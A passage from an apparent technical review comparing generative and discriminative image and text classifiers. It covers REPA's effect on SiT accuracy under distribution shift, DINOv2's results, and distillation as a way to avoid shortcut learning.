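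Results for text are mixed. On CivilComments, adding p(x) did not help in Li and colleagues' experiment, but Kasa and colleagues' medium and large pseudo-generative models did better than BERT.

For images, Sudakov and colleagues' results allow a comparison in the opposite direction, in which discriminative or self-supervised features help a generative model. Representation alignment (REPA) trains a generator's internal features to match those of a network that has learned from images without labels. Sudakov and colleagues tested SiT, the flow-matching model, with and without it:

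| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gaussian noise | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 69.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 31.1% | 10.4% |
| SiT with REPA | 73.3% | 29.6% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 16.9% |

Alignment improved accuracy on every test, with the largest gains under noise. The final classifier still compared likelihoods. Part of the gain may come from the images used to train the other network's features. A related method, REG, lowered ImageNet accuracy to 45.1%, so adding such features does not always help.

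A discriminative head can also do well without generative pretraining. DINOv2 beat the random-order generative classifier on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, though not on sketches. The benefit of diffusion features against attacks is therefore little reason to expect the same benefit under natural shift. A fair test would train generative, contrastive and supervised encoders on the same images, give each the same head, and score them on natural shifts and spurious correlations.

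Sudakov and colleagues suggest distillation as another route, in which a fast discriminative network learns to copy a generative classifier's answers. The result would depend heavily on the images used. If almost every cow stands on grass, a generative teacher and a network that relies on grass will give nearly the same answers, so the student can copy the teacher and still learn the shortcut. On unlabelled photos of cows in other places, their answers would differ, and the student could learn from the difference.
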